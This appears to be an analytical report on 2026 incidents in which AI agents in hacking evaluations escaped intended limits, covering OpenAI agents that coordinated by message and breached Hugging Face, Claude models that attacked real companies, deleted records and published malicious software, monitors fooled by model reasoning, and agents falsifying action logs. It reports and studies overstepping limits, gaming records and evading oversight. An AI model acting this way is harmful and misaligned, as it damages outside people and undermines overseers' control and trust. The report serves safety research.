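OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and in early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired the service and evaluations resumed, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know about the messages. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a breach.

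### Incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI

Anthropic has described four incidents, all in hacking exercises from one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The instructions also didn't list which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public versions. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work.

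| Model | Difficulty in the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Its target became unreachable, and it had no working way to end the task | Tried to abort eight times, and broke into outside systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Attacked the company in four runs, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
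| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system and downloaded files, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan depended on a public software library | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security firm's live database |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new software to check it. The library removed the software within an hour. Ordinary users seem to have escaped harm partly by luck.

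UK AISI had a similar experience with Mythos 5, although its testers had deliberately turned on internet access, as they normally did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes one case in which an agent used social engineering to manipulate people.

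Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and that couldn't be solved within its limits.

An earlier training decision may have contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found this version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. Its tests had shown a difference in the right direction, but were too imprecise to establish that it mattered.

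### What harm potential would have shown

An estimate of harm potential could have marked all of these tests as dangerous. In each one, a model skilled at hacking was instructed to hack, with reduced safeguards and hours to work without human involvement. At UK AISI, the model also had an open internet connection. An engineer could have listed all of these features before the first run.

The Anthropic incidents show how such an estimate could still have gone wrong. Because the written description said "no internet access", a prediction based on it might have been that the model could damage only a simulation. Rating the tests correctly would have required considering what the model could do if the isolation failed, as hazard analysis does, or checking the network directly. Such a check would have been worthwhile, because Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred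 if the environments had been isolated as intended.

OpenAI's case is harder, because its isolation had passed earlier tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A high rating for harm potential would have justified more monitoring as well as stronger barriers. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

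Testers had thus reduced the safeguards in some of the situations where their models could do the most damage. This combination makes an average failure rate misleading. A rate measured on customers' ordinary work would have given little information about these tests.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on similar tasks, and most never joined the exchange of messages. Finding the dangerous runs within a test would have required an estimate of attempt probability as well as harm potential.

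### What a forecast of attempts would have needed

For such an estimate, it was probably most useful to know which tasks were impossible or seemed so. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved before.

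OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks before the attack, but it reported their importance only afterwards. Some earlier evidence had suggested that they mattered. METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 had linked hard tasks to agents overstepping their limits, and the models in *PropensityBench* chose a forbidden tool more often when the permitted one kept failing and the pressure rose.

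A predictor should also have considered whether the agent could stop. Anthropic reran its internal research model from the point where the target had shut down, with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four steps every time. From a later point, when it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps only 40 per cent of the time. A company could apply this result by giving its agent an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done.

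The timing of instructions also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when Anthropic reminded it which systems were within the exercise immediately before a harmful step, but 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier. An estimate made before a long task can therefore go out of date while the agent works, even if its permissions stay the same.

Forecasts based on ordinary use could also have been far too low. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the same model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. ChatGPT records would therefore have been poor training data for predicting the model's behaviour in these evaluations.

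Differences between models were just as large. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, none of eight production models attacked the simulated company, but a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. Training history may therefore help predict dangerous behaviour. In support of this, OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to its internal model, and that training had rewarded them.

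### When a model mistakes reality for a test

The argument about the safe-to-dangerous shift concerns a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Anthropic's incidents involved almost the reverse error, with Mythos 5 repeatedly describing the real internet as a simulation and treating harmful actions as part of the exercise. In the simulated version, every run with severe harm involved a model that thought the situation was at least partly fake. Those models were right, so the rates of harm in the simulation are hard to apply to real systems.

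Anthropic at first accepted the model's stated belief. On 30 July it described the three incidents it knew about as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards carrying on. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems, whereas the original had clearly recognised about 1 per cent as real during the incident.

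Stronger hints that the systems were real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. When it was about to commit to its plan, these hints raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went beyond the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs either way. It abandoned the original route only after an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet. Asking the agent whether its actions could do real harm would therefore have been a poor way to predict what it would do next.

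The biased reasoning that made harm more likely would also have made it harder to detect. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the records of the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the events as unreal. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

None of this is good evidence about scheming. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. OpenAI's agents came closer to the worst-case assumption, which includes coordination between copies of a model. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. The agents appear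 to have done this to get a better score. Safeguards have to withstand such behaviour whatever the motive. A control evaluation that tested one agent at a time would have missed the coordination.

### Why the incidents don't give rates

It is tempting to turn these cases into an estimate of how often agents break out of tests. The published numbers could support almost any answer:

| Source of the count | Runs with an incident | Total examined | Apparent rate |
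|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's test | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 | About 141,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The totals measure different things. UK AISI counted repeated runs of one risky exercise with an open internet connection. Anthropic's wider search included many records of work that didn't involve hacking and gave the model no way to reach the internet. A useful rate would be based only on runs in comparable situations, including those where nothing happened. Nobody has published the number of runs that gave a model an impossible hacking task and an accidental internet connection.

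Searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of records that contained the fourth incident, from January. The other companies that run such tests may not have searched as thoroughly, or may have found incidents and kept them private.

Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined one attack after reading each other's messages. Counting 700 separate decisions would overstate how well the incident predicts what the next group of agents will do, but treating the whole incident as one decision would leave out the agents that refused to take part.

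METR's proposed log would help only if companies also recorded uneventful runs, or at least a random sample of them. Without those, a predictor could learn what incidents have in common but not whether thousands of harmless tasks share the same features.

### How outsiders judged Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can examine a developer's reasons for a safety judgement before an incident tests it, but they usually depend on the developer for the evidence.

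Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that the danger of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of mid-July. It had previously rated this danger "very low", and it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support that rating. The assessment focused on Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic said it might be wrong because its models might be better at covert action or recognise tests more often than it believes, or because their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

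Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In safety-case terms, they relied on inability more than on control or trustworthiness, so their agreement provides little evidence that Anthropic could control a more capable model or predict when one would misbehave.

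The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This doubt is serious because an assessment is informative only to the extent that its result would differ if the risk were higher. If an assessment always gives the result "low" when the risk is low, but also does so nine times in ten when the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the odds of high risk by only a tenth.

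The Mythos 5 incidents give some support to these doubts. Anthropic's case against severe hidden misalignment rests partly on its alignment assessments, and its pre-release audits did not reveal how recklessly this model could act. Anthropic replies that the incidents involved more severe forms of known faults, not a new kind of misalignment. If so, they cast more doubt on the sensitivity of its audits than on its conclusion about catastrophic risk.

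Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's review relatively lightweight, and they judged only Anthropic's account of its evidence. The version they saw included examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's reports on the danger of AI automating research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. For the August edition, METR received extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.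 Assessors can therefore agree that a risk is low but disagree about how soon it might rise.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, thinks much of the discussion about auditing AI companies is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has taught the models to do well only on those tests. The companies' broader claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

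Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can. They would form hypotheses about risk and test them in varied ways, rather than check a finished safety case line by line. Publication would let rival companies try each other's methods on their own systems, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate about standards. Readers could judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

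The first version of Anthropic's July account gave readers only the company's statement that its models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic has since published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can look for signs that the model knew it wasn't in a simulation and judge whether its reasoning was biased. They still can't rerun the experiments that led the company to revise its account unless they have access to the model.

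Publishing an investigation has drawbacks, and several affected the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. The investigators left out their own prompts and code. They knew that harsh or revealing reports could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Detailed reports could also help attackers, or end up in the training data of later models and make those models better at recognising tests.

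A developer could reduce some of these problems by publishing forecasts before it publishes the sensitive details. For a predictor of dangerous situations, outsiders would need the definition of harm, the predictor's estimates, fixed in advance, the number of tasks in each risk group, and the number of incidents later found in each. They would also need to know how thoroughly the developer had searched the groups it rated as safe. They could then check, without seeing customer data or attack details, whether the flagged tasks were more dangerous. To check whether the developer had missed any incidents, an investigator would still have to read a random sample of the underlying records.
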